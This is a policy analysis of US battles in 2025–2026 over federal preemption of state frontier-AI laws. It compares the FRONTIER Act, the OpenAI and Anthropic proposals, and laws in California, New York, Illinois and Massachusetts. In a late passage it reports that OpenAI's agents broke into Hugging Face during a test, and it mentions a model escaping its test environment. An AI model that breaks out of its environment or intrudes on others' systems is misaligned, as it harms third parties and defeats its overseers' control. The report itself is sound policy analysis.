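Trump signed the order on December 11, 2025, after the new attempt in Congress also failed. The order's litigation task force had the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argued that the president has no power to "eliminate" state laws.

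xAI went furthest in using the courts. It sued Colorado over its 2024 law on discrimination by AI systems, and the Justice Department brought a case too. Neither case produced a ruling on the law. Colorado's legislature rewrote it first, and Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on May 14, 2026. The new law relies mainly on notices to the public, and EPIC complained that it drops many safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may have helped to weaken the law, though they established nothing about whether a state may pass one like it.

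On July 1 the Federal Trade Commission voted 2 to 0 to ask for comments on a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's would be "impliedly preempted" wherever it conflicted with federal regulation. EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law.

On March 20, 2026, the White House published recommendations asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". EPIC said they offered little protection for the public. By then both OpenAI and Anthropic had accepted state laws that imposed real duties, and in June both would propose even stricter federal rules. The industry's request for a single rule had started to diverge from the administration's request for a light one.

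### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

Reps. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft on June 4 to get comments before introducing a formal bill (Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). In an opinion article published the same day, they wrote that AI policy "can only be built to last" if both parties write it, according to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper (*Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). The draft would have given CAISI a permanent legal basis and $300 million over three years (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*).

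The most common objection was to the three-year ban on state laws about model development. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project told Gizmodo that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling" and gives nothing in return (Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation*). The draft did offer something, including mandatory outside audits. Haworth's point about the ceiling was stronger, because states would have had to wait until the ban ended to go beyond those audits.

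Seven weeks later, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a rewritten version of the draft, the FRONTIER Act (U.S. House of Representatives, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026). By September it had six sponsors, three from each party (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026).

| | Great American AI Act (draft, June) | FRONTIER Act (July) |
|---|---|---|
| State laws it would displace | Those aimed at the development of AI models | Those that place "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports |
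| How long preemption lasts | Three years | No end date in the preemption section |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |
| Main federal official | Director of CAISI | New under secretary of commerce for AI security |

The word "new" in the preemption section could mean any duty that the federal act doesn't contain, or only duties that a state adds after Congress acts. Under the second reading, SB 53 might remain in force. Most commentators assume that the act would override existing state laws.

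The FRONTIER Act is also much stricter. It would let the secretary of commerce suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from certain causes. A first order could last 45 days, and a final order 90 days, with renewals. A developer that ignored an order could face fines of $10 million a day. The president and other agencies could not restrict a model on the same ground in any other way.

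Safety groups mostly praised the bill. *What They're Saying*, Rep. Lori Trahan's collection of reactions, quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who called it by far the best AI safety bill yet introduced anywhere. Trahan's office wrote that the sponsors had narrowed the preemption after seven weeks of feedback. The collection quotes no AI company. This is only weak evidence that no company endorsed the bill, because sponsors choose whom to quote, but they would have had good reason to include an endorsement from OpenAI or Google.

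*FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, from Americans for Responsible Innovation, criticizes the bill's preemption of state laws and points out that whistleblowers would have no way to report violations. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which studies audits of AI companies, wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. Scott Peters, a California Democrat, supported the bill in Rep. Jay Obernolte's announcement as an alternative to "a fifty-state patchwork", a phrase the industry uses.

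### Two preemption clauses from June 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan for federal law in June 2026. OpenAI's came out two days before the Great American AI Act. Both companies wanted Congress to require safety plans, outside checks and incident reports. Both also accepted that a federal law might displace some state laws, but they disagreed about when it should do so and to what extent.

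OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) starts from what OpenAI calls reverse federalism, in which large states pass similar laws and Congress then adopts them. OpenAI says that once there is a "comprehensive federal framework", Congress should override state laws that address "the same frontier safety risks", which include cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, loss of human control, and AI that speeds up its own development.

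OpenAI also wanted CAISI to test the most capable models before release, and this time the tests would be mandatory. But CAISI could only recommend changes, and the developer would decide whether to release the model, then publish the findings and its response to them. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

Anthropic (2026) wrote in its *Advanced AI Framework* that Congress should not preempt state law unless it passes a federal regime that "meets or exceeds the strongest measures" in Anthropic's own proposal. Even then, the company said, Congress should displace state law only for the functions it expressly takes over. In a shorter version, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the company wrote that preemption should be "surgical".

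| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| When state law gives way | Once a comprehensive federal framework is in place | Only if the federal law is at least as strong as Anthropic's proposal |
| What gives way | State laws on the same frontier safety risks | State laws on functions that Congress expressly takes over, such as testing models or licensing evaluators |
| What states keep | Other subjects, such as youth protection, electricity and AI education | Everything else, including people's right to sue under state law |
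| Implied preemption | Not addressed | Courts should not infer it, and should resolve doubts in the states' favor |
| Effect of obeying the federal law | No "blanket safe harbors" from liability | No immunity and no presumption that the company acted properly |
| Federal power to stop a release | None | Several options, including fines, bans on further releases and limits on models already in use |

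OpenAI's plan scores 2 for strictness because it includes outside audits and tests. Anthropic's scores 3 if Congress chooses one of the options for blocking a model, although Anthropic wrote that policymakers could start with something lighter.

Both companies supported stricter federal rules than they had in 2025. OpenAI, which had offered voluntary cooperation, now offered mandatory testing in exchange for preemption. Anthropic, which had accepted preemption in return for a transparency law, now also wanted outside evaluation and some power to block or deter dangerous releases.

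### How the clauses would treat one state audit law

Suppose that Oregon passes an audit law for frontier developers with four parts:

1. Every year, an auditor licensed by Oregon checks whether the developer is following its plan for preventing catastrophes.
2. If the auditor finds a serious failure, Oregon's attorney general can ask a state court to delay the developer's next release.
3. The auditor also tests how the developer's chatbot responds to teenagers who talk about harming themselves.
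4. Anybody who is injured can use the auditor's report as evidence in a lawsuit.

The effect of Anthropic's clause depends on the federal law, so the table shows it twice. The middle column shows the effect if Congress passes OpenAI's plan. The last column shows the effect if Congress passes Anthropic's plan, with a federal agency that can ask a court to block a model, and expressly takes over testing, evaluator licensing and blocking.

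| Part of the Oregon law | OpenAI's clause, under OpenAI's plan | Anthropic's clause, under OpenAI's plan | Anthropic's clause, under Anthropic's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Annual audit | Displaced | Stays | Displaced |
| 2. Delaying a release | Displaced | Stays | Displaced |
| 3. Teenagers and self-harm | Stays | Stays | Stays |
| 4. Use in lawsuits | Unclear | Stays | Right to sue stays, but there is no Oregon audit to cite |

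The middle column follows from Anthropic's first condition. Oregon keeps its whole law because OpenAI's plan has no way to block a dangerous model and so falls short of Anthropic's proposal.

Part 2 shows the largest practical difference. OpenAI's clause would displace any state rule on catastrophic risk, even kinds the federal law doesn't have. Oregon would lose its power to delay a release, and no federal body would gain that power. Anthropic's clause would displace state rules only for the functions Congress takes over, so if Congress took over testing but not blocking, Oregon could still go to court.

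It is unclear whether OpenAI's clause would override Part 4. OpenAI wrote that developers should remain accountable for severe harms, which suggests that injured people could still sue. But a special rule about how to use a catastrophe audit in court could count as a law on the same risks, so a judge would probably have to decide.

### Objections to each clause

The gap in part 2 is the main weakness of OpenAI's clause. OpenAI replied, in effect, that a new agency should not have a veto over releases. It wanted CAISI to build expertise and credibility first, and argued that safety checks should draw on several sources instead of "a single institutional gatekeeper". Companies that broke the reporting and safety rules would still face penalties. This is a reasonable argument against giving CAISI a veto immediately, but a weaker one for taking the same power away from the states in the meantime.

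Timing is also a problem because OpenAI wanted mandatory testing to begin once CAISI was ready but gave no date. If Congress counted the framework as "in place" as soon as it passed the law, states could lose their powers years before federal testing began. Vermont's food labels similarly gave way to a federal rule that took years to arrive. OpenAI could answer that audits and incident reports, which its plan borrows from the states, could start much sooner. Congress could also avoid the gap by tying preemption to the first completed tests, which is close to what AVERI wanted from the FRONTIER Act.

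Anthropic's clause has a different problem because somebody has to decide whether a federal law is strong enough. The FRONTIER Act shows how hard that could be. Its emergency orders go further than most of Anthropic's options, because the secretary of commerce could act before going to court. Its 72-hour deadline for incident reports is also tighter than Anthropic's 15 days. But it covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, while Anthropic proposed 10^25, a tenth as much. Anthropic could call the act stronger or weaker than its own proposal, depending on which feature it picked.

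The condition makes more sense as advice to Congress than as a test for judges. Lawmakers can use it to predict which bills Anthropic is likely to support, and they can argue about whether the company is applying it fairly. It also means Anthropic would turn down some federal ceilings that would lower its compliance costs.

After Anthropic's plans became a public controversy in the autumn, some social media users suspected another motive and asked whether its strategy would put open-source competitors at a disadvantage. Anthropic had tried to limit the burden on small developers by covering only companies with more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or more than $1 billion in yearly AI research spending. Those thresholds protect start-ups, but they don't help a large company that releases its weights and can't withdraw a model after an agency restricts it.

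### Anthropic's leaked bill

In October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. A spokesperson said the bill "represents the proposals" in the June framework, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Safety advocates thought the bill was much weaker than the framework.

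The draft would have displaced state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, and left child safety and civil rights laws alone. So far this was similar to the FRONTIER Act. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, identified several differences:

- Evaluators would not need a license and could certify themselves. Bullock warned that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits.
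- The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could block a model. The court would decide without deferring to the department, and would have to weigh the harm that an order might do to the developer.
- State legislatures and courts could not suspend a model on the ground of catastrophic risk.
- The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model.

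Both bills required much the same level of danger to justify blocking a model: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. The main difference was that the FRONTIER Act would let the government block a model and defend its decision afterward, while Anthropic's draft would require it to win in court first.

Some of this had a basis in Anthropic's June framework, which listed enforcement through the courts as one safeguard against an agency abusing its power, but also suggested letting an agency act provisionally when a catastrophe was imminent. The company had reason to worry about abuse, because it was in a long dispute with the Pentagon and the government had used export controls against two of its models in June. Hashim considered the draft the work of a company trying to protect itself, but thought its rules on security and on AI that automates AI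 research were better than the FRONTIER Act's.

The draft's preemption is harder to reconcile with the framework. In June, Anthropic had asked Congress to preserve claims under state law and to read any preemption narrowly, but the draft would stop state courts from suspending a model. It would also let evaluators certify themselves, which falls short of the licensing and standards Anthropic had suggested, so it is doubtful that the draft met the company's own condition for displacing state law.

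Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". Within days, Anthropic told lawmakers it would rewrite the preemption wording, which it called "not precise enough" (Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

On December 7, Amodei said that some congressional offices had asked for legislative language, and that his team had gone further than it should have by writing a complete document with overly broad preemption language. He had not read it himself, and he said Anthropic's position on regulation had not changed, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*.

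His account is hard to reconcile with the October statement, in which the spokesperson presented the bill as the framework in legal form. Because Anthropic published the framework under its own name, it is better evidence of what the company's leaders want to be known for, while the draft is better evidence of what its lobbyists were prepared to offer in private.

### After the midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the result won't end the patchwork of state laws but could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. Unless the FRONTIER Act somehow passes first, it will lapse with the old Congress, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

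Trahan has already moved away from the version she introduced with Obernolte. On November 19 she published a summary of the bill that calls for "floor preemption", meaning the federal act would override weaker state laws but leave in place those that protect people more.

A federal floor would suit Anthropic better than OpenAI. Anthropic never asked for a single rule as an end in itself, and its framework would leave states with full authority until Congress passes something strong. OpenAI asked for "a single national framework", which a floor would not provide. In the cost model, a floor also does not lower compliance costs, so companies that mainly want uniformity would gain little from supporting one.

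With a federal floor, someone must still decide whether a state rule is stricter than the federal one. A 24-hour reporting deadline clearly protects people more than a 72-hour one, but the hypothetical Oregon audit is harder to judge. The FRONTIER Act would require a federally licensed organization to assess the largest developers at least every six months. Oregon could argue that a yearly audit by a different organization adds protection, while a developer could argue that it only duplicates the federal work. Broadband Breakfast listed who decides such cases among the main issues for the next Congress.

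Any bill would also need Trump's signature, or two-thirds of both houses to override a veto. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026), an article for the free-market Cato Institute, sees a chance for light regulation because the president wants a light touch and the new majority wants to pass something. The result could equally be no law, since a bill that sets a floor states can exceed gives the White House little of the uniformity it has sought since 2025. Companies that dislike a bill may only need to persuade the president to veto it.

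Amodei said that he would personally join Anthropic's lobbying in the coming months, in the states as well as in Washington.

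## Which state laws have companies backed, fought or reshaped since 2025?

While Congress argued about preemption, three states passed laws on frontier models: California in September 2025, New York that December and Illinois in the summer of 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic now support all three, although OpenAI began supporting California's only after the governor had signed it. They disagree about a Massachusetts bill that would make developers hire outsiders to test their models several times a year for catastrophic risks.

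The table scores each measure on the scale from the second section, where 1 means publishing or reporting and 2 means outside audits or tests.

| Measure | Heaviest duty | Score | Support | Opposition | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and report incidents | 1 | Anthropic; OpenAI after signing | Andreessen Horowitz, which objected to state AI bills in general | In force since January 2026 |
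| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Much the same, with a 72-hour deadline | 1 | Anthropic, OpenAI | Leading the Future campaigned against its sponsor | Signed; takes effect January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Publish safety reports, in return for protection from some lawsuits | 1 | OpenAI | Anthropic | Did not pass |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly outside audit of the company's compliance | 2 | OpenAI, Anthropic | A group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, and other trade groups | Signed July 2026 |
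| Massachusetts Senate proposal | Outside evaluation of the models' dangers every 120 days | 2 | Anthropic | OpenAI, Google | In negotiation between the two chambers |

### California's SB 53

Scott Wiener wrote SB 53 after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. SB 53 covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations and places its heaviest duties on those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. The law also protects whistleblowers, lets the attorney general seek civil penalties and requires the state to review the rules every year, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

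In SB 53, Wiener left out most of what companies had disliked in SB 1047, including the shutdown requirement, the duty of reasonable care and the customer checks by cloud companies. A draft of the bill would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement too. CSIS found the same pattern elsewhere, where strict state bills failed and modest ones that resembled what the industry already did became law.

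Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before the legislature's final vote. It argued that as models became more powerful, competition might push developers to disclose less about safety, and that a law binding all of them would remove that pressure. It also worried that the 10^26 threshold might miss some powerful models, and it wanted developers to give more detail about their tests. In December 2025 it became the first major company to publish a plan for complying with the law, as Wu (2025) reported in *Anthropic’s Plan to Comply With State AI Law*. Compliance probably took little extra work, because Anthropic had been publishing a safety policy voluntarily for two years.

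Andreessen Horowitz opposed state AI bills as a group, so no amendment to SB 53 could have met its objection. Two of its executives argued that such bills could violate the Constitution's Commerce Clause by restricting trade between states, according to AI News' *Anthropic backs California’s AI safety bill SB 53, breaking with tech opposition*.

OpenAI neither endorsed the bill nor asked Newsom to veto it. On August 12, 2025, it published a letter asking him to bring California's rules into line with federal and international ones. OpenAI (2025) wanted the state to treat a developer as compliant if it had a safety agreement with a federal agency such as CAISI, or had signed a parallel framework such as the EU's Code of Practice, a set of voluntary commitments linked to the AI Act. In the letter, OpenAI compared state regulation of AI with California's Environmental Quality Act, which made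 housing much harder to build.

OpenAI had already signed both the federal agreement and the European code, so under its own proposal it would have met the requirements of California's law before it passed. In March 2025, OpenAI had asked the federal government to exempt developers from state laws if they volunteered for federal testing. Five months later, it asked California to grant a similar exemption itself.

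California accepted a small part of the idea in SB 53, which lets the state recognize a federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least as strict. OpenAI later praised the law as a path toward "harmonization," most likely referring to this provision.

### New York's RAISE Act

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was much stricter than SB 53. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a research institute, described it as one of three leading state bills centered on transparency, but New York's also barred developers from releasing any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. That version comes close to 3 on the strictness scale because the state could have gone to court over a release.

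Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December on the understanding that legislators would amend it. The amended law follows California's in most respects, including the $500 million revenue threshold. It drops the ban on dangerous releases and cuts the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. It keeps New York's shorter reporting deadline and creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to oversee developers.

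OpenAI takes some credit for these changes. Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, called governors "incredibly important" in Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy*, and said that Newsom and Hochul were particularly sensitive to the economic cost of an overly strict law. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Politico that OpenAI had weakened New York's law by pressing Hochul to match California's. Newsom's spokesperson denied that any one company had engineered the governor's decisions, and Hochul's office did not comment.

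Both men have reasons to exaggerate. A lobbyist benefits from looking influential, and OpenAI had subpoenaed Calvin over his work on SB 53. But they agree on the direction OpenAI was pushing, and the text of the law changed in that direction.

Meta and Google have also backed super PACs that had put $10.7 million into ten California legislative races by May 2026, Politico reported.

### The two Illinois bills

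In 2026 Illinois legislators considered SB 3444, which would have protected frontier developers from lawsuits over catastrophic harms if they had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it. SB 1047 would have let courts examine a company's safety plan when deciding whether it had been careful enough, whereas under SB 3444 publishing a plan would have helped protect the company from being sued.

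The Illinois legislature passed SB 315 instead. It adopts the disclosure and reporting rules of California and New York and adds a yearly outside audit of whether each company is following its own safety policy. Only the very largest developers have to comply. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Wants to Rewrite Its Washington Playbook With ‘Reverse Federalism’ Strategy* reported in May that Anthropic was backing a competing bill, but both Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed SB 315 by the time the Illinois House passed it unanimously at the end of the month.

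Groups with money from Andreessen Horowitz took opposite sides on SB 315. The American Innovators Network opposed it, while Build American AI, an arm of Leading the Future, announced its support after the bill passed, according to Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*. Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill in mid-July.

Calvin told Politico that OpenAI's endorsement pleasantly surprised him, because he had expected the company to push for a copy of the California and New York laws without the audits. He thought it looked like a "deliberate reset". A less flattering explanation is that the bill was likely to pass anyway and the audits weren't demanding. An auditor who checks whether a company follows its own policy does little to fix a weak policy. Transformer took the endorsements as a sign that neither company expected compliance to be difficult.

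### The Massachusetts proposal

Massachusetts began by copying California's law. Senator Barry Finegold's bill, which a committee approved as Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 2630* (2025), had the same title and left outside audits optional. In July 2026, the Senate made the rules much stricter and attached them to a $575 million economic development package, which it passed on July 24 (Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill* (2026)).

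The strictest parts come from an amendment of the day before, Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026). It would require three kinds of checks on large frontier developers:

- Every 180 days, the developer publishes a report on the catastrophic risks its models pose. The report must also cover models that it uses only internally, if they are much more capable than any it has released.
- Every year, an outside auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law's other requirements, much as in Illinois.
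- At least every 120 days, an independent evaluator makes its own assessment of each type of catastrophic risk. The evaluator gets access to the developer's most capable models, judges whether the developer's latest risk report is complete and well reasoned, and looks at how far the models can automate AI research. It then publishes its findings.

Evaluators could not depend financially on the developer, though the developer could pay them at market rates. To protect trade secrets and national security, the developer could restrict note-taking or make evaluators work on its premises. The attorney general would write standards for evaluators and look into licensing them. Ryan (2026) explains in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* that catastrophic risk means events that kill or seriously injure at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in property damage, and that the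 state could not use evaluators' findings to stop a company from developing AI.

Anthropic called the Massachusetts proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country." Encode and the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group that had also backed the California, New York and Illinois laws, support it too. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reported in September that Google and OpenAI opposed it. OpenAI had written to Finegold and the legislators negotiating the final bill on August 18 and 19, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (2026). In the letters, OpenAI asked Massachusetts to copy Illinois and warned that "fragmented oversight" would make for an "unhappy result" (PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*).

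Anthropic also paid for a MassINC Polling Group survey of 1,264 registered voters, which the group published three days before the Senate debate. Three-quarters supported making the largest AI companies assess catastrophic risks, publish safety plans and report serious incidents, with penalties for failing to comply. Two-thirds wanted Massachusetts to take a leading role rather than wait for the federal government (Koczela (2026), in *How Massachusetts Sees AI*).

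The poll is weak evidence about the dispute between the companies. Its main question described a law much like California's, which OpenAI also supports, and the interviews took place before the Senate added evaluations every 120 days. The question on how likely serious risks were gave examples such as chemical and biological harms, which probably raised the numbers. Still, 56% of Republicans strongly supported the average proposed rule, so support was not limited to one party.

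The House version of the economic development package has no frontier AI rules, and it passed 148 to 2. Negotiators from the two chambers have been trying to agree on a single text since July 30, and the bill will die with the session if they don't finish by January 5, 2027 (Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*). Governor Maura Healey did not include AI safeguards in her original proposal, and her administration is trying to attract AI companies. In September she called for federal regulation (NewBostonPost (2026), in *Maura Healey Calls For Federal AI Guardrails ‘Before It’s Too Late’*), which leaves open whether she would accept the Senate's rules.

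The Senate's text would start the audits and evaluations on January 1, 2027, so a deal on the last day of the session would come after they were supposed to begin. The attorney general would have another year to write standards for evaluators, so the first evaluations would probably take place without them.

### Reverse federalism and its weak point

Lehane told Politico that large Democratic states were going to regulate AI whatever the industry said. His strategy for OpenAI was to influence what kind of laws they passed, so that several big states would "mirror each other" and create a national standard without Congress. Congress could then write that standard into federal law.

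In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, an essay published around the time Pritzker signed SB 315, Lehane (2026) wrote that every state law should include a published safety framework with risk assessments, reports of serious incidents, and independent audits. He warned against "policy creep" beyond these. He also thought that states should not conduct highly technical reviews or take on significant national security risks, because federal experts have better resources and access to classified systems.

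This plan has two advantages over waiting for Congress. It has already produced binding rules in three states, which the industry's campaign for a moratorium would have prevented. It should also make a federal law easier to pass, since members of Congress from those states would be voting for something their constituents already have. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report by John Bailey for the conservative-leaning American Enterprise Institute, makes the related argument that mandatory transparency is the right place to start because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

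Laws that have to match are hard to improve. Once several states share a standard, any state that strengthens it breaks the match, and a company can object to the difference without discussing whether the stricter rule is a good one. Lehane's model for the plan is the industry's campaign for similar state privacy laws. Privacy advocates saw those laws as giveaways, particularly because they did not let people sue over violations. No federal law has replaced them.

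OpenAI accepted audits in Illinois, although the California and New York laws did not include them, and Lehane concedes that state laws "will not all be identical". The company could therefore argue that its standard has already changed. But it did not agree to a change in Massachusetts, and if the standard changes only when OpenAI agrees, the company has a large say over its own regulation.

### Did OpenAI object to the difference or the strictness?

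OpenAI's public argument in Massachusetts was about inconsistency, which Donnie Fowler, who runs its state policy work, said "doesn't mean safer. It just means confusion." The cost model from the third section separates the cost of inconsistency from the cost of strictness. In its invented example, a much stricter fourth state law raised a company's costs by $22 million, of which $2 million came from having another different law to follow and $20 million came from the stricter standard.

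The actual ratio could be different, but the Massachusetts text suggests that strictness is the larger part here too. Its yearly audit is similar to the one in Illinois, and it adds evaluations that would be a lot of work but not confusing. Fowler made much the same point when he compared the Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking the engine apart and putting it back together.

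His more substantial objection was that the reviews would slow the release of cybersecurity models that could protect people against the risks that worry lawmakers. The amendment doesn't require a developer to wait for an evaluation before releasing a model, so any delay would be indirect. Evaluators would need access to the models and answers to their questions, often from the same staff who are preparing the next release. With at least three evaluations a year, this could take considerable time from release work.

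Lehane's argument about expertise applies only partly to Massachusetts, where private evaluators rather than state officials would do the technical reviews. But those evaluators might well lack the classified information needed to judge whether a model helps someone build a biological weapon. A federal testing office could get that information.

### OpenAI's request to strengthen SB 53

On August 21, 2026, days after its letters to Massachusetts, OpenAI asked California to make SB 53 stricter. A month earlier, its agents had broken into Hugging Face during a test, and the law had not required the company to tell anyone. OpenAI wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, require developers to monitor them for serious incidents, and strengthen cybersecurity protections throughout development. The Next Web described OpenAI as the first major developer to call for changes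 to the law, though Anthropic had listed improvements it wanted when it endorsed the bill a year earlier.

OpenAI's proposal defined a serious incident narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organization's security controls and expose its confidential information. A model that escaped its test environment and tampered only with its own developer's computers would not have counted.

OpenAI's two positions can be reconciled, even though both proposals would have covered some unreleased models, because the proposals differ in who checks the models. In California, OpenAI proposed that developers monitor their own models and report what they find, while the Massachusetts proposal would have had outsiders examine the models and publish their conclusions. Both positions fit Lehane's three elements, because his list includes incident reports but not frequent independent evaluations. They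 fit less well with his wish for matching state laws, because an amended SB 53 would have differed from the New York and Illinois laws until those states copied it.

Calvin welcomed the request because policymakers were still surprised that a model could be dangerous before its release, but he thought OpenAI's account of its support for SB 53 "a little funny". Miles Brundage, who used to run policy research at OpenAI and now leads AVERI, wrote that companies could not complain about an irresponsible race "while fighting commonsense guardrails". The request also came in the last days of California's legislative session.

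California legislators were still working on the same gap in December. A bill called the Assure Act would put outside safety auditors in major AI companies and extend the state's rules to more companies and to model development (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*). OpenAI has already asked for one of these changes, and its position on outside auditors will better show how far its support goes.

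### Anthropic's ratchet

Anthropic wants each state law to be stricter than the last. Cesar Fernandez, its head of state and local government relations, explained this approach to Politico and WIRED in July 2026. He told WIRED that the 2025 laws were an important start, but that requiring companies to disclose and report on themselves was no longer enough for the strongest models. Amodei had written much the same in June, calling for "more serious and binding regulation of AI", according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

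Part of the argument for the ratchet is that if models improve every few months, a fixed standard gets weaker relative to them, so a state that copies a two-year-old law is falling behind. Anthropic also rejects the idea that states are obstructing the federal government. Beauclarine Thomas, another of its lobbyists, said it was "a question of state action versus no action" (GBH's *Most Mass. voters support proposed AI regulations now up for debate* (2026)).

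Stricter state laws may also change what Congress does. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project told Transformer that safety advocates "have a stronger hand to play when stronger laws are on the books", because they would refuse to trade those laws for something weaker. When SB 315 passed, Obernolte was offering mandatory transparency in exchange for blocking state laws. Transformer predicted that any federal deal would now need outside audits. A week later, Obernolte and Trahan's draft included them. SB 315 may have influenced the draft, but they had been negotiating for a while, and Trahan might have insisted on audits anyway.

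The most serious objection to the ratchet is that fifty states tightening their rules at different times could create overlapping and conflicting duties. So far the conflicts are less serious than that suggests, because a company that meets the strictest state's deadline also meets the others. This may not hold for evaluation. If Massachusetts and Illinois each decided who counts as a qualified evaluator, a developer might have to pay two organizations to examine the same model, and the two might use different tests and disagree.

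Nobody knows yet which tests would be right. Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that evaluations that reliably measure what they are meant to measure remain "notoriously difficult" to construct. Experts also disagree about which risks matter most. A state that requires evaluations now might commit developers to methods that turn out to be poor. Supporters can answer that evaluators will learn by doing regular evaluations, and that the Massachusetts text lets them choose the methods. The text also lets a developer hire different specialists for different risks.

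Stricter state laws could also lead to a federal law that overrides them. DeShazo and Freeman's theory predicts that companies facing stricter state laws will push harder for a federal ceiling, and each new state law gives Anthropic's competitors another reason to do so. Anthropic has felt this pressure too. Its draft bill, which leaked in October, would have displaced state laws on outside evaluation, including the kind it had supported in Massachusetts a month earlier. Both texts would at first let evaluators vouch for their own independence, but the Massachusetts one would have the state's attorney general write standards for them, while Anthropic's draft would have denied the Commerce Department that power.

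### Youth safety

OpenAI has taken a different approach to laws that protect children from chatbots, starting with California's voters. The committee behind a ballot measure, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, named the company as a sponsor in its filing. California's legislature can't change a law that voters have passed unless the measure allows it or voters agree, so a company that writes a successful ballot measure can lock in the rules for a long time.

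In March 2026 a coalition of child safety and civil liberties groups asked OpenAI to withdraw the measure. EPIC (2026), a member of the coalition, argued that the protections were too narrow and that the measure would limit families' ability to sue. At least seven families had already sued OpenAI over suicides or psychiatric hospitalizations of teenagers that they linked to ChatGPT. The coalition wrote that a company with OpenAI's record should not write the rules.

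By the end of August, OpenAI was supporting SB 1119, a bill that legislators had written. It would require companies that offer companion chatbots to determine users' ages, assess risks before offering a product to young people, and undergo independent audits. They would also have to protect minors from harmful content, give parents controls, and limit targeted advertising. In its letter to Newsom, OpenAI (2026) called these "thoughtful, meaningful safeguards" and said that California could set "a strong standard".

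The letter doesn't mention a patchwork of state laws, although other states were acting too. PYMNTS reported that Rhode Island had enacted chatbot safeguards in June and that legislators in Utah and South Carolina were working on children's online safety. A year earlier, OpenAI had told the same governor that differing state rules could slow innovation and help China.

OpenAI explains the difference by saying that it regards youth protection as a subject for the states and frontier safety as one for Washington. It has been fairly consistent about this since its letter on SB 1047, which also left several subjects to California. The division makes sense in terms of expertise, because a state doesn't need classified information to judge how a chatbot talks to teenagers.

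Another likely reason is the cost of complying. ChatGPT already had a version for teenagers with many of the protections in SB 1119, and a company can change how a chatbot treats users in one state without retraining the model. Evaluations of a model's dangers apply to the model itself, wherever people use it. This difference would explain why OpenAI supported independent audits in California within two weeks of opposing independent evaluations in Massachusetts.

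## What do the same companies say about European and international rules?

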